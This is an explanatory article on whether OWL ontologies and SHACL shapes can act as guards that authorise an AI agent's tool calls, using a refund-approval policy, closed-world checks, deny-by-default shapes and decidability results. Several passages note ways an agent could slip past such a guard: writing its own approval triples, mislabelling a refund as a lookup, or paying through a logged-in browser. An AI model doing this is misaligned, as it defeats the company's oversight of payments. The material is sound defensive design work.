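# Can declarative ontology constraints express what an AI agent is allowed to do?

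## Ontologies, constraints and the authorisation of an action

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A hospital's ontology might state that every surgeon is a doctor and that every operation has exactly one patient. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the Web, has produced two languages for such work. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is used to infer new facts from stated ones, and SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is used to check whether data meets stated conditions.

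Some engineers propose also using both languages to decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, for instance by sending emails, editing files or moving money. The company that runs the agent usually has rules about such actions. A rule in OWL or SHACL is declarative, meaning that it states a condition and a general-purpose program works out whether the condition holds. People can read, change and test the rule without touching the model. It is harder to say whether OWL and SHACL can express the rules that companies actually have, because that depends on how the two languages work.

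### Graphs, classes and properties

Both languages operate on data in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), W3C's general format for facts. An RDF statement, usually called a triple, has a subject, a property and an object. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) includes the example "Bob is a friend of Alice". A set of triples is called an RDF graph because it can be drawn with the subjects and objects as points and the properties as arrows between them. The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a program can follow the arrows from a refund to the person who approved it, and from that person to a job title.

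A class is a category, such as Person or Refund. A property is a kind of relation, such as *is a friend of* or *amount*. A triple with the property *type* puts a thing into a class, as in (Bob, *type*, Person). The ontology adds general statements about classes and properties, for example that every manager is an employee.

RDF names things with identifiers that look like Web addresses, so that two databases can refer to the same person. W3C points out that RDF makes no assumption about what an identifier stands for. An identifier for a manager called Kim refers to Kim only by convention among the people who use it.

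### Inferring and checking

A reasoner is a program that takes an ontology and some facts and works out what else must be true. For example, it derives "Kim is an employee" from "every manager is an employee" and "Kim is a manager". OWL is designed for this kind of inference. An ontology can give a property a *range*, the class to which its objects belong; in the RDF primer, the range of *is a friend of* is Person. A reasoner uses the range as a premise rather than a requirement, which can surprise people used to databases. Given "Bob is a friend of Rex", it concludes that Rex is a person. Suppose a company declares the range of *approved by* to be Manager, hoping to stop junior staff from approving refunds. If a trainee approves one, the reasoner concludes that the trainee is a manager. It reports a contradiction only if the ontology also states something incompatible, such as that no trainee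 is a manager.

SHACL checks whether a graph satisfies a set of constraints. These are grouped into shapes, and W3C's vocabulary file for the language defines a shape as "a collection of constraints that may be targeted for certain nodes". In *A Review of SHACL*, Pareti and Konstantinidis (2021) write a shape formally as ⟨s, t, d⟩, where s is a name, t is a target definition that picks out nodes of the graph, and d is a constraint that those nodes must satisfy. A graph is valid if, for every shape, every node that t picks out satisfies d. In their example, the target is the class Employee and the constraint is to have at least one office number. Anne is an employee and the graph lists no office number for her, so the checker reports a violation at Anne. Members of the class Client can lack office numbers because the target does not cover them.

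W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), the draft of the language's central specification, forbids the checker from changing the data or the shapes during validation. The checker outputs a report with a single true-or-false value for the whole graph and an entry for each violation, which identifies the node and the kind of constraint violated. The difference between the two languages' jobs reflects how they handle unstated facts. OWL treats an unstated fact as unknown, while SHACL generally treats it as false.

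The division of labour between checking and reasoning is less clear than it was. Even a plain SHACL checker follows chains of subclass statements, so a shape about managers also covers a regional manager if the data graph states that regional managers are managers. Organisations often store such statements with their class definitions instead, and a checker looks there only if it has that option and someone has switched it on. A set of shapes can also require a fuller kind of inference, and a checker that cannot supply it must report a failure. W3C's *First Public Working Draft* of SHACL 1.2 Rules adds rules that derive new triples from existing ones. This overlap has caused some confusion. In January 2026, a comment in *WG Revision*, a design review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group, noted that the description of one new SHACL feature mentioned inferencing of its own, while the specification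 seemed to leave reasoning to outside systems.

The core of SHACL 1.2 was still a Working Draft on 28 August 2026, and the version in force dates from 2017. The working group's co-chairs had planned to apply in January for Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites implementers to try out a specification, and in March they described the text as "close to finalising" (messages in Seaborne, 2026).

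### Where the guard sits

An agent acts through tool calls. The language model writes the name of a function and its arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount, and the software around the model runs the function. A guard is a program outside the model that checks each proposed call before it runs. It describes the call as an RDF graph, adds the company's records on the people and orders involved, and runs a checker or a reasoner over the result. The guard lets the call through if it passes, and otherwise blocks it and can return an explanation to the agent. A SHACL shape can include a message for this.

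Access control engineers distinguish the component that decides whether an action is allowed from the component that enforces the decision. OWL and SHACL can help only with the decision. If the agent can also reach the payment system some other way, perhaps through a browser where an employee is logged in, the guard never receives the refund request and can't block it, however good its rules are.

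SHACL 1.2 has a property for giving a software agent instructions in ordinary language. Checkers ignore it during validation. A company can use it to tell the model about a rule, which may well reduce the number of refused calls, but the constraint stops the call when the model does not follow the instruction.

A guard also has to control its own inputs. SHACL lets a data graph name further sets of shapes, which the checker should then add to the ones it uses. It also lets one set of shapes switch off a shape from another. These features are useful for sharing shapes, but together they are dangerous in a guard that accepts triples written by the agent, because one of those triples could point to a set of shapes that switches off the refund rule. The designer can easily prevent this by fixing the shapes in advance and discarding any such pointer.

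Sometimes a check produces no verdict. W3C allows the checker to report a failure, for example when it runs out of resources, and leaves the result undefined when the shapes break the syntax rules. Checkers do not have to test for invalid syntax, so the designer of a guard has to test the shapes before using them. The designer also has to decide what the guard does when there is no verdict, and for a tool that moves money, the safe choice is to refuse the action.

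### A refund of 800 dollars

Suppose that a customer-service agent proposes to refund 800 dollars. The company's policy is that a refund of more than 500 dollars needs approval by a manager other than the requester. The final clause has a purpose even when the requester is software, since an agent may run under the account of an employee who is a manager. With *ex:* as a prefix for the company's own vocabulary, the guard's description of the call comes to six triples:

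```
ex:refund17   rdf:type         ex:Refund .
ex:refund17   ex:amount        800 .
ex:refund17   ex:forOrder      ex:order5521 .
ex:refund17   ex:requestedBy   ex:agent4 .
ex:refund17   ex:approvedBy    ex:kim .
ex:kim        rdf:type         ex:Manager .
```

The first four triples describe the call and the session in which the agent made it. The last two must come from other sources, such as an approval system and a staff directory. Without the fifth, the graph describes the same refund with no approval on record.

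In OWL the policy takes three axioms, OWL's term for the general statements of an ontology. The notation here is the one known as Manchester syntax:

```
Class: LargeRefund
    EquivalentTo: Refund and (amount some xsd:decimal[> 500])
    SubClassOf:   approvedBy some Manager

DisjointProperties: approvedBy, requestedBy
```

The upper block defines a large refund as a refund with an amount above 500 and states that every large refund has some approver who is a manager. In logical notation, this is Refund ⊓ ∃amount.(> 500) ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Manager, where ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "has some" and ⊑ means "is a kind of". The last line states that nobody is both the approver and the requester of the same thing. This rule also applies to small refunds, so the OWL version is slightly broader than the English policy.

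The same policy as a SHACL shape looks like this:

```
ex:RefundShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Refund ;
  sh:or (
    [ sh:path ex:amount ;
      sh:minCount 1 ;
      sh:maxInclusive 500 ]
    [ sh:path ex:approvedBy ;
      sh:minCount 1 ;
      sh:class ex:Manager ;
      sh:disjoint ex:requestedBy ]
  ) .
```

The shape targets every refund. A refund passes if it has an amount and no amount above 500, or if it has at least one approver, every approver is a manager, and no approver is the requester. This is stricter than the policy in English. If Kim and a trainee both approve the refund, it meets the policy but fails the shape.

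Such choices can also leave an action unchecked when a rule should apply to it. The language that Pareti and Konstantinidis reviewed has four ways to select targets: a particular node, the members of a class, the subjects of a property, or its objects. The 1.2 draft adds a "where" target, which selects every node that conforms to another shape. An author could use it to target refunds over 500 directly, which would read more like the policy. But a range constraint applies to every value of the property. If a faulty record gives one refund two amounts, 400 and 800, the 400 fails the test "over 500", so the refund falls outside the target and the approval rule never applies to it. The version with two alternatives still checks this refund, because 800 exceeds the limit in the first alternative and the refund then has to pass the second.

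### Permission, prohibition and obligation

Policies consist of permissions, prohibitions and obligations. A permission states that the agent may do something, such as look up an order. A prohibition states that it must not do something, such as send a customer's address to anyone else. An obligation states that it must do something, such as log every refund. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, defines them in terms of one another. If O(a) means that act a is obligatory, then a is prohibited when O(¬a) holds, that is, when not doing a is obligatory. In the weakest sense, a is permitted when it is not prohibited. The refund policy is a conditional prohibition, even though it uses the word "needs", because the agent must not issue a large refund without approval and no manager has a duty to approve one.

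Neither OWL nor SHACL has operators for these notions. A SHACL report shows whether the data conforms, and the guard's designer chooses to treat a conforming call as permitted. Under this convention, any call that is not prohibited is permitted. A node that no shape targets causes no violation, so an agent can issue 800 dollars of store credit if nobody has written a shape for that class of call. A company that wants to forbid everything unless a rule expressly allows it has to build that in, for instance by having the guard refuse any call whose class is not on an approved list.

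Unexpected arguments raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Pareti and Konstantinidis observe that all of SHACL's core constraints except one ignore triples whose property the shapes do not mention. If the refund function gains a new argument that sends the money to a different bank account, the refund shape above does not check it. The exception is *sh:closed*, which limits a node to a fixed list of properties and is probably worth using on any shape that describes a tool call.

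Obligations fit this arrangement least well because the guard runs only when the agent proposes an action. If an agent has a duty to notify the customer and proposes nothing, it can breach that duty without triggering the guard.

### Four questions in one

Asking whether ontology constraints can express what an agent may do raises four questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

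Declarative ontology constraints can more or less express the refund rule. A cap of 2,000 dollars in refunds per customer per month requires a running total, and exempting hospitals from the approval rule requires a way for one rule to override another.

The agent waits while the checker runs, so the check has to finish in time. For some combinations of language features, no procedure is guaranteed to finish with the right answer. Even within SHACL, the work required varies. W3C warns that, in the worst case, a checker may have to go through every node in the graph to compute a "where" target.

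A company might want to check the policy itself for errors before the agent starts work. It might ask whether two rules contradict each other, or whether Tuesday's version allows a refund that Monday's version blocked. Validating the six triples above is little help with these questions, because validation examines one graph and the questions concern every graph that could arise.

A checker cannot verify that the recorded facts are true. It may find the triple linking *refund17* to *kim* by *approvedBy* even if Kim never approved anything. If the agent can write that triple, or if a forged email can lead an employee to record it, the 800 dollars will be paid out even though the rule is written correctly.

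## How OWL and SHACL treat missing information

Suppose the customer-service agent proposes the 800-dollar refund before anyone has approved it. The guard's description of the call then lacks the *approvedBy* triple linking *refund17* to *kim*. The policy forbids this refund. The SHACL shape blocks it, but the OWL ontology does not.

### No approval on record

The reason is that the two languages define "true" differently. OWL defines it using models. A model is a possible state of affairs in which every axiom and stated fact holds, and it can contain people and events that aren't in the graph. A statement follows from the ontology and the graph when it holds in every model of the two together. The ontology and the graph contradict each other only when no such model exists.

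The refund without an approval has many models. Since 800 is more than 500, *refund17* is a large refund in all of them, and the axiom about large refunds implies that it has an approver who is a manager. In one model the approver is Kim, and in another it is a manager who is not in the graph. The reasoner therefore finds no contradiction. It infers that some manager approved the refund and, from the axiom that separates approvers from requesters, that this manager is not *agent4*, but it cannot determine who the manager is.

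SHACL has nothing like these models. The checker examines one structure, the graph it received. In the 2017 standard, W3C defines *sh:minCount* by counting value nodes, which in this case are the objects of the refund's *approvedBy* triples:

V = { v : (refund17, approvedBy, v) ∈ G }

The constraint holds if V has at least one member. Here V is empty, so the shape's second alternative fails. The first also fails because 800 exceeds 500, so the checker reports a violation. The report identifies *refund17* and the "or" constraint, but it usually omits why each alternative failed. The shape should therefore include a message about approval so that the agent can respond sensibly to the refusal.

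Logicians call OWL's treatment of unstated facts the open-world reading and SHACL's the closed-world reading.

An engineer can still get a refusal out of OWL. The guard could add a statement that *refund17* has no approver, which contradicts the axiom. But it can add this only after searching the approval records and finding nothing, so the guard has then applied the closed-world reading itself. A neater method is to ask the reasoner for a proof of approval instead of a contradiction. The ontology defines a class of approved refunds:

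```
Class: ApprovedRefund
    EquivalentTo: Refund and (approvedBy some Manager)
```

The guard allows a refund of more than 500 dollars only if the reasoner proves that it belongs to this class. If no approval is on record, the reasoner cannot prove this and the guard refuses the refund. The engineer has to delete the axiom that every large refund has an approver, or the reasoner will prove that all large refunds belong to the class. The guard also has to check for contradictions first, because every statement follows from contradictory premises. If Kim both requests and approves a refund, the contradiction would let the reasoner prove that the refund is approved.

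### Conditions with nothing to test

SHACL can also allow an action because information is missing. In the refund shape, only *sh:minCount* detects a missing approval. The other two conditions, that every approver is a manager and that no approver is the requester, check only the approvers in the graph, so a refund with no approver satisfies both.

The refund shape has a gap of this kind because it doesn't require a requester. If the guard fails to record who made the request, the test that the approver and requester differ has nothing to compare, so Kim could request a refund and then approve it.

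Targets create a more serious problem, because a node that no shape targets causes no violation. Suppose the software describing the calls labels this one *ex:Payout*, or omits the label. The refund shape then selects nothing, the report marks the graph as conforming, and the guard lets the payment through.

A missing statement about subclasses has the same effect. In one of the standard's examples, a shape targets persons. In the graph, doctors are a subclass of persons, Who is a doctor, and House is a nephrologist. The checker selects Who but skips House, because no triple connects nephrologists with persons.

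Software errors can do this too. Apache Jena, an open-source toolkit for RDF, once had a bug, since fixed, that made class targets skip the members of subclasses. The query that Pareti and Konstantinidis give for class targets also omits subclasses, although the standard includes them.

Users have run into the problem outside access control. On a W3C mailing list, one user complained that SHACL returns the same result for valid data and for data that looks nothing like what the shapes describe. Another user, Thomas Francart, also needed to tell the two cases apart and thought this need was rather common. Francart solved the problem by building a query from each shape's target and running it separately to check whether the shape had matched anything.

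Some products now help with this. Franz's AllegroGraph database prints the number of nodes it checked, and a validator from the software company Cognite warns about rules whose target class has no members. Neither feature is enough for a guard, which must confirm that the checker examined the action the agent is about to take. The guard's graph includes company records, which may well contain last week's refunds, so the checker could report dozens of checked nodes and still have skipped the new refund.

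### Refusal by default

Holger Knublauch, an editor of the SHACL specifications, answered the complaint on the mailing list by recommending *sh:targetNode*, which names the node to check. The checker evaluates the shape even if that node occurs in no triple. Pareti and Konstantinidis point out that an empty graph can therefore be invalid.

A guard can use this by giving every proposed action the same identifier, such as *ex:currentAction*, and aiming one shape at it. That shape lists the kinds of action that the company permits:

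```
ex:ActionShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetNode ex:currentAction ;
  sh:or ( ex:OrderLookupShape
          ex:SmallRefundShape
          ex:ApprovedRefundShape ) .

ex:ApprovedRefundShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:class ex:Refund ;
  sh:closed true ;
  sh:ignoredProperties ( rdf:type ) ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:amount ;
                sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:forOrder ;
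                sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:requestedBy ;
                sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:approvedBy ;
                sh:minCount 1 ;
                sh:class ex:Manager ;
                sh:disjoint ex:requestedBy ] .
```

An action passes only if it conforms to at least one shape on the list. If nobody has written a shape for store credit, the guard blocks store credit. An unlabelled refund also fails, because the class is now a condition the action must meet. In the earlier shape the class was part of the target, so an unlabelled refund was never checked. The guard should derive the label from the name of the function in the call, because an agent that chose its own labels could label a refund as a lookup.

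The *sh:closed* line rejects unexpected arguments. It permits only the properties in the shape's own *sh:property* entries and those on the list of ignored properties. The *type* property is on that list because SHACL does not exempt it automatically. Simply adding *sh:closed* to the earlier refund shape would block every refund, because that shape lists its properties inside the two alternatives of an "or", and the standard does not count properties listed there.

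Closing a shape restricts only the triples that start at the node. It ignores triples that point to the node, and Pareti and Konstantinidis note that SHACL has no equivalent constraint for them. The restriction also doesn't extend to linked nodes. If the refund function accepts a recipient with a name and an account number, the recipient becomes a separate node and needs its own closed shape.

Each shape on the list must also require something, because a closed shape that only sets upper limits would accept an empty description. The class condition prevents this. The shapes should not refer back to themselves, since W3C leaves the meaning of recursive shapes undefined.

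W3C's SHACL 1.2 draft adds another way to tie a node to a shape, using a triple in the data graph with the property *sh:shape*. This suits a guard less well than a fixed target does, because the check won't run if that triple is missing. The draft also changes which results make a report negative. Any result does so under the 2017 standard, but in the draft, results marked as trace or debug don't count by default, and a checker may let its users change which levels count. A guard's designer should fix which levels count, or a rule that someone marked "debug" during testing will keep reporting violations without blocking anything.

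Basing access on permission rather than exclusion is an old idea in computer security. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on principles that date from 1975, calls it *fail-safe defaults*. The best argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to permit something legitimate, the agent fails at a task and somebody complains. If the engineer forgets to prohibit something harmful, nobody complains, and the company may not find out until the money is gone. The drawback is upkeep, because every new tool and every new argument needs a change to the shapes. A team that spends its week dealing with wrong refusals will be tempted to write looser shapes.

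### Two names for one manager

Some rules require two people. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* calls this *separation of privilege* and gives the example of a missile that takes two parties to launch. Suppose the company wants two different managers to approve any refund over 5,000 dollars.

In OWL, the condition is *approvedBy min 2 Manager*. If this is an axiom about such refunds and only Kim approves, the reasoner again infers that a second manager did so too. Requiring a proof that the refund has two approvers also causes a problem, because the reasoner cannot prove this even when Kim and Lee have both approved. Unlike many logical languages, OWL does not make the unique name assumption, under which different names always refer to different things, so *ex:kim* and *ex:lee* could be two names for one person. The guard would refuse a proper refund until the ontology stated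 that Kim and Lee are different people. A staff directory could generate such statements for everyone if it records which accounts belong to the same person.

An OWL reasoner may infer that two names refer to the same individual in order to satisfy an upper limit. Suppose the ontology allows each refund at most one requester, and the graph lists both *agent4* and *agent7* for the same refund. The reasoner concludes that they are the same agent, whereas a database would reject the second entry. The reasoner reports a contradiction only if the ontology states that the two agents differ.

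SHACL counts names. If Kim has an ordinary account, *ex:kim*, and an administrator's account, *ex:kimAdmin*, and the directory lists both as managers, Kim can satisfy *sh:minCount 2* by approving a refund from each account. Kim can also get around the rule against approving one's own request by requesting the refund from one account and approving it from the other, because *sh:disjoint* only checks that the names differ.

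The repair is to count something that belongs to the person and not to the account. A SHACL path can take two steps, from the refund to its approvers and from them to their employee numbers:

```
sh:property [
  sh:path ( ex:approvedBy ex:employeeNumber ) ;
  sh:minCount 2 ] .
```

The value nodes form a set, so two accounts with the same employee number contribute one value, and Kim's double approval fails. This check is reliable only if another constraint requires each account to have exactly one employee number. The directory must also store each number in the same form, because the number 42 and the text "42" count as two values.

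### Inference before validation

SHACL applies no inference by default, apart from following chains of subclass statements. A designer can run a reasoner first and validate the enlarged graph, which can prevent mistaken refusals. For example, the approval system might record "Kim *approved* refund17" when the shape requires an *approvedBy* property on the refund, so a legitimate refund fails validation. If the ontology declares the two properties to be inverses, a reasoner adds the missing triple and the refund passes.

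The same procedure can also make an invalid refund pass validation. If a trainee approves a refund, the SHACL shape rejects it when validation runs first but accepts it when inference runs first, because the range axiom classifies the trainee as a manager. This requires only very basic inference. Some reasoners also create a placeholder node for anyone who must exist according to the axioms. With the OWL version of the refund policy, such a reasoner would add an anonymous approver to the 800-dollar refund. This approver would be a manager other than *agent4*, so the SHACL shape would accept a refund that nobody approved.

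Identity statements can help with one rule and damage another. OWL has a property, *owl:sameAs*, for stating that two names refer to the same thing, and a reasoner that applies it fully copies the triples of each name to the other. Suppose that the directory uses it to link Kim's two accounts:

| Rule and situation | Validation alone | Inference, then validation |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvers required; Kim approves once | refuses, correctly | permits, wrongly |
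| Approver must not be the requester; Kim uses one account for each | permits, wrongly | refuses, correctly |

In the first case, the reasoner turns one approval into two *approvedBy* triples, one for each account. In the second case, it lists both accounts as requester and as approver, so the two sets of names overlap and *sh:disjoint* fails. Counting employee numbers checks the two-approver rule correctly with or without inference.

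Adding a rule can also make a valid graph invalid. Pareti and Konstantinidis describe a company where every employee must have a manager and every manager must have a department. Eve manages the IT department, and Fiona works for Eve. The graph is valid until a rule adds that every manager is an employee, which makes Eve an employee without a manager. Neither the original data nor the rule is obviously wrong, and whoever wrote the constraint probably hadn't thought about the person at the top.

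Closed shapes are especially sensitive to reasoning before validation. *Effects of Entailment in SHACL Validation of Closed Shapes* (Zacouris, Ke and Acosta, 2026) gives the example of a shape that lets a person have only the properties *knows* and *has dog*. Bob has a dog and passes. The ontology states that having a dog implies having a pet, so the reasoner adds that Bob has a pet, and he then fails because *has pet* is not on the list. Ordinary OWL reasoning only adds triples, so it can create violations of a closed shape but never remove them. In a guard, these added violations cause needless refusals.

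To measure the effect, Zacouris and colleagues used two extracts from DBpedia, a public database derived from Wikipedia, with about 535,000 and 912,000 triples. They took 30 shapes and closed 3, 6, 15 or all of them. Basic inference added few violations in some tests. A larger set of OWL rules added a great many in every test, probably because *owl:sameAs* copied properties between nodes and duplicated the violations.

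Their remedy is to rewrite the shapes in advance. A program builds a tiny graph in which one node has every permitted property, runs the reasoner on it, and adds any new properties the node gains to the permitted list. This reduced the number of violations under both sets of rules and hardly changed the total running time.

The remedy makes sense for data quality, but it is riskier in a guard. With basic inference, the rewritten shapes permit the additional properties with any value. An agent could state one of those properties directly, with a value it chose, and the closed shape would no longer reject it. It seems safer to validate the description of the call with closed shapes before any inference, while it contains only what the guard's software wrote. The guard can then add the company's records, run the reasoner, and check the approval rules on the result. The ontology for that second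 step should include statements about subclasses and inverse properties, but not range axioms or axioms that guarantee an approver, because those axioms produce the facts that the shapes are meant to check for.

The choice also affects whether two checkers give the same result. In its review of SHACL 1.2, the W3C TAG asked whether optional support for inference could harm interoperability. Knublauch replied in August 2026 that support had been optional since the first version and that interoperability can be limited. A designer who relies on inference inside the checker should at least declare it in the shapes with *sh:entailment*, so that a checker that does not support it reports a failure and the guard can refuse. Without the declaration, such a checker would validate the graph without the inferred facts and return an ordinary result.

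### Which records to treat as complete

The open-world reading suits knowledge that people collect bit by bit. A hospital's records never list everything true of a patient, and a missing entry for a penicillin allergy often means that nobody asked, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the patient has no allergy. The open-world reading also makes it safer to combine databases. Whatever a reasoner infers from one hospital's records still follows when a second hospital's records are added, although the two sets may contradict each other. Under a closed-world reading, a new record can overturn a conclusion that rested on its absence.

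Authorisation is different because the company decides what counts as an approval. If its policy recognises only approvals in the approval system, then a refund with no entry there has no approval, even if Kim agreed to it in person. The company's knowledge of the world is as incomplete as the hospital's, but the closed-world reading is correct here because the company has made the record a condition of permission.

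This argument covers rules that require a record to exist, but not rules that require one to be absent. Suppose the agent must not issue refunds to customers under investigation for fraud. A shape for this rule would reject any refund whose customer has an open investigation in the graph. If the fraud team's database is offline, or the guard's software fails to load it, the investigation will be missing from the graph and the refund will pass. A closed-world check therefore refuses an action when a required permit is missing from the data, but allows it when an objection is missing. Refusal by default does not prevent this, because the refund still matches a permitted shape.

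An author can rewrite such a rule to require a record. The shape then requires a fraud check result of "clear" for this customer, instead of checking that no investigation exists. If the database is offline, there is no result, and the guard blocks the action. For an agent that orders medicines, the shape should likewise require an entry stating that someone asked about allergies and the patient reported none. This means more work for the people who keep the records, so it is probably worthwhile only for rules where a wrong permission would do real harm.

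The same guard can still use OWL to infer that a regional manager is a manager or that a gift card is a means of payment. Treating unstated facts as unknown does no harm for these inferences. The guard then decides whether to allow the action by running a closed-world check, or by looking for a proof of permission, over records that the company has agreed to treat as complete.

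## Proofs about which policies can be checked and compared

Checking a refund, finding rules that contradict each other and comparing Tuesday's version of a policy with Monday's are three different problems, which Pareti, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2020), in *SHACL Satisfiability and Containment*, define separately. With G for a graph, M for a set of shapes and G ⊨ M for "G is valid under M", they are:

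| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Validation | Does G ⊨ M hold for this graph? |
| Satisfiability | Is there any graph G for which G ⊨ M holds? |
| Containment of M₁ in M₂ | Is every graph that is valid under M₁ also valid under M₂? |

A program can always answer the first question if no shape refers back to itself, but no program can always answer the other two for SHACL as a whole.

### Dead rules and loosened rules

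Suppose the finance team writes a shape that requires a manager's approval for refunds over 500 dollars. The security team separately writes a closed shape that allows only a refund's amount, order and requester, mistakenly omitting *approvedBy*. No refund over 500 dollars can then pass, because it violates the finance team's shape without an approval and the security team's shape with one. Smaller refunds still pass, so a test on ordinary refunds may well not reveal the conflict.

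The two shapes together are still satisfiable, since a graph with no refunds is valid. The engineer has to ask the narrower question of whether any node can be a refund over 500 dollars and conform to both shapes. Pareti and colleagues also define this question, and they regard a constraint that no node can meet as a likely design error even when the whole set of shapes is satisfiable.

Comparing a policy before and after an edit takes two containment checks. If the old policy is contained in the new one, the edit blocks nothing new, and if the new policy is contained in the old one, the edit permits nothing new.

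The original refund shape rejects a refund that both Kim and a trainee approved, because it requires every approver to be a manager. Suppose an engineer fixes this by changing "every" to "at least one" in both of the shape's alternatives, for consistency. A refund now passes if at least one of its amounts is 500 or less, or if at least one approver is a manager and no approver is the requester. The original policy is contained in the new one, but not the reverse. The engineer expected this, because the refund that Kim and the trainee approved now passes. However, a refund with no approver and two amounts, 400 and 800, now passes too.

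If the comparison returned only "not contained", the engineer could not tell that there was a second counterexample. The engineer should add the intended exception to Monday's version and compare the versions again. Any remaining counterexample is something nobody meant to allow.

### The refund shape as a formula

To find out which of these questions a program can answer, Pareti, Konstantinidis and Mogavero (2021), in *Satisfiability and Containment of Recursive SHACL*, translate SHACL into first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", extended with counting and with paths of any length. A triple such as (refund17, *approvedBy*, kim) becomes the statement approvedBy(refund17, kim). Each shape gets a predicate Σ that is true of the nodes that conform to it. One formula then states the shape's target and another states its constraint. The refund shape comes out like this:

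```
∀x. isA(x, Refund) → Σ_refund(x)

∀x. Σ_refund(x)   ↔ Σ_small(x) ∨ Σ_approved(x)

∀x. Σ_small(x)    ↔ (∃y. amount(x, y))
                    ∧ (∀y. amount(x, y) → y ≤ 500)

∀x. Σ_approved(x) ↔ (∃y. approvedBy(x, y))
                    ∧ (∀y. approvedBy(x, y) → isA(y, Manager))
                    ∧ ¬(∃y. approvedBy(x, y) ∧ requestedBy(x, y))
```

The first line is the target, and the other three define what it means to conform. The graph is valid exactly when all four formulas are true of it. The shape is satisfiable exactly when the formulas are, and logicians have studied the satisfiability of formulas for a century. We can test whether Tuesday's constraint is contained in Monday's by checking whether any node can meet Tuesday's and fail Monday's.

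In the translation, "is a Manager" means a direct *type* triple, but a SHACL checker also follows chains of subclass statements. Before comparing policies this way, an engineer should write out the subclasses of Manager as alternatives.

To apply the test y ≤ 500, a checker only has to compare two numbers, but a program that reasons about all possible graphs has to account for which numbers exist. Pareti and colleagues give the example of a node that must have four different integers as values, all greater than 0 and at most 5, and none of them 2 or 3. No graph can satisfy this condition because only 1, 4 and 5 qualify, but this can't be deduced from the condition's logical form alone. They solve the problem by adding formulas that state how many values can meet each combination of such tests.

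### One graph, one query

Validation is easy by comparison because x and y range over the nodes of one finite graph. A checker can first find which nodes conform to the shapes that refer to no other shape, then check the shapes that refer to those, and so on up to the refund shape. With k shapes and n nodes, it decides whether a node conforms to a shape at most k × n times, and it always finishes.

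The whole check also fits into a query in SPARQL, W3C's query language for RDF. The query looks for a violation of any shape, that is, for a node x such that

target(x) ∧ ¬constraint(x)

If the query returns nothing, the graph is valid. A company can therefore run the guard's check inside the database that already holds its staff and order records.

Pareti and colleagues warn that the known translation of policies into queries does not support comparing two policies through their queries, although database researchers have studied query containment for decades. The translation relies on the assumption that testing which of two values is larger is no harder than testing whether they are equal. This is true when checking a given graph, but not when reasoning about all graphs.

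### Which features make comparison undecidable

A problem is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right answer. Satisfiability and containment are undecidable for core SHACL, and one of the proofs uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to determine whether copies of a finite set of square tile types can fill an infinite quarter-plane, given rules about which types may lie next to or above each other. Logicians showed in the 1960s that no program can do this for every set of tiles.

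Pareti and colleagues write shapes that a graph can satisfy only if it contains a correct tiling. Each node is a cell, its class is its tile, and the shapes require a neighbour to the right and a neighbour above. The hard part is forcing the cells into a grid, where going right and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then right. In one version of the proof, a single path includes both routes as alternatives, and a constraint lets it reach at most one node. No program can decide whether such shapes are satisfiable, because it could then also solve the tiling puzzle, which is undecidable.

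That proof needs only sequence paths, alternative paths and counting, all of which appear in ordinary shapes. Other combinations are harmless. The base fragment in the map below contains "and", "or" and "not", tests on single values, references to other shapes, and "at least one".

| Features added to the base fragment | Satisfiability and containment |
|---|---|
| None, or sequence, alternative and zero-or-one paths | ExpTime-complete |
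| Counting, *sh:disjoint*, *sh:equals*, alternative and zero-or-one paths | NExpTime-complete |
| Every kind of path, and *sh:disjoint* | decidable in doubly exponential time |
| Sequence paths and *sh:equals* | undecidable |
| Sequence paths, alternative paths and counting | undecidable |
| Sequence paths and counting | open |
| *sh:lessThan*, alone or with other features | no decidable case known |

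An ExpTime-complete problem can be solved in at most exponential time in the size of the input, but no procedure solves every case in polynomial time. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. NExpTime sets the same exponential limit for a procedure that may guess an answer and then verify it. The input here is the policy, not the company's data, so a policy of thirty shapes may be manageable despite the exponential bound.

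The refund shape adds only *sh:disjoint* to the base fragment. The list of permitted actions, which makes the guard refuse by default, also needs *sh:maxCount 1*, a form of counting. Both policies fall in the second row, so a company can always compare two versions of either, given enough time.

The rule that two different managers must approve is harder to classify. To stop Kim from approving twice from two accounts, the shape counts the employee numbers at the end of a two-step path. This fix combines sequence paths with counting, which Pareti and colleagues list among the open cases, so it moves the policy out of the part of SHACL where comparison is known to be possible. If the guard's software instead copies each approver's employee number onto the refund as a direct property, the path has one step again and the policy returns to the second row.

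The undecidability proofs allow infinite graphs, so they may not apply to a company's graphs, which are finite. Pareti and colleagues leave the finite case open for most of the undecidable combinations, including both in the table, though they expect some of these to be undecidable on finite graphs too.

Allowing infinite graphs can change whether a policy is satisfiable, even where both the finite and infinite cases are decidable. Suppose a policy requires every escalated request to lead to exactly one further escalated request, allows no request to receive more than one escalation, and names a first escalated request that receives none. An infinite chain of requests satisfies this policy but no finite graph does, so a tool that allows infinite graphs would report it as satisfiable even though no real set of records could meet it.

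The guard can still check each refund against a policy full of sequences, alternatives and counts, and the check will finish. It may also still be possible to compare two particular policies, even though the general problem is undecidable. A program can try larger and larger graphs, looking for one that passes Tuesday's policy and fails Monday's. If a finite one exists, the program will eventually find it, and it would find the refund with two amounts almost immediately. If none exists, the search never ends, so it can prove that an edit loosened the policy but not that it didn't.

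### Shapes that refer to themselves

All of this assumes that no shape refers back to itself, directly or through other shapes. The 2017 standard and the 1.2 draft both leave the meaning of such recursive shapes undefined, so a checker may support recursion in its own way or report a failure. W3C says it wanted to allow many ways of building a checker. Without recursion, a checker can send a fixed list of SPARQL queries to a database and doesn't need to handle cycles.

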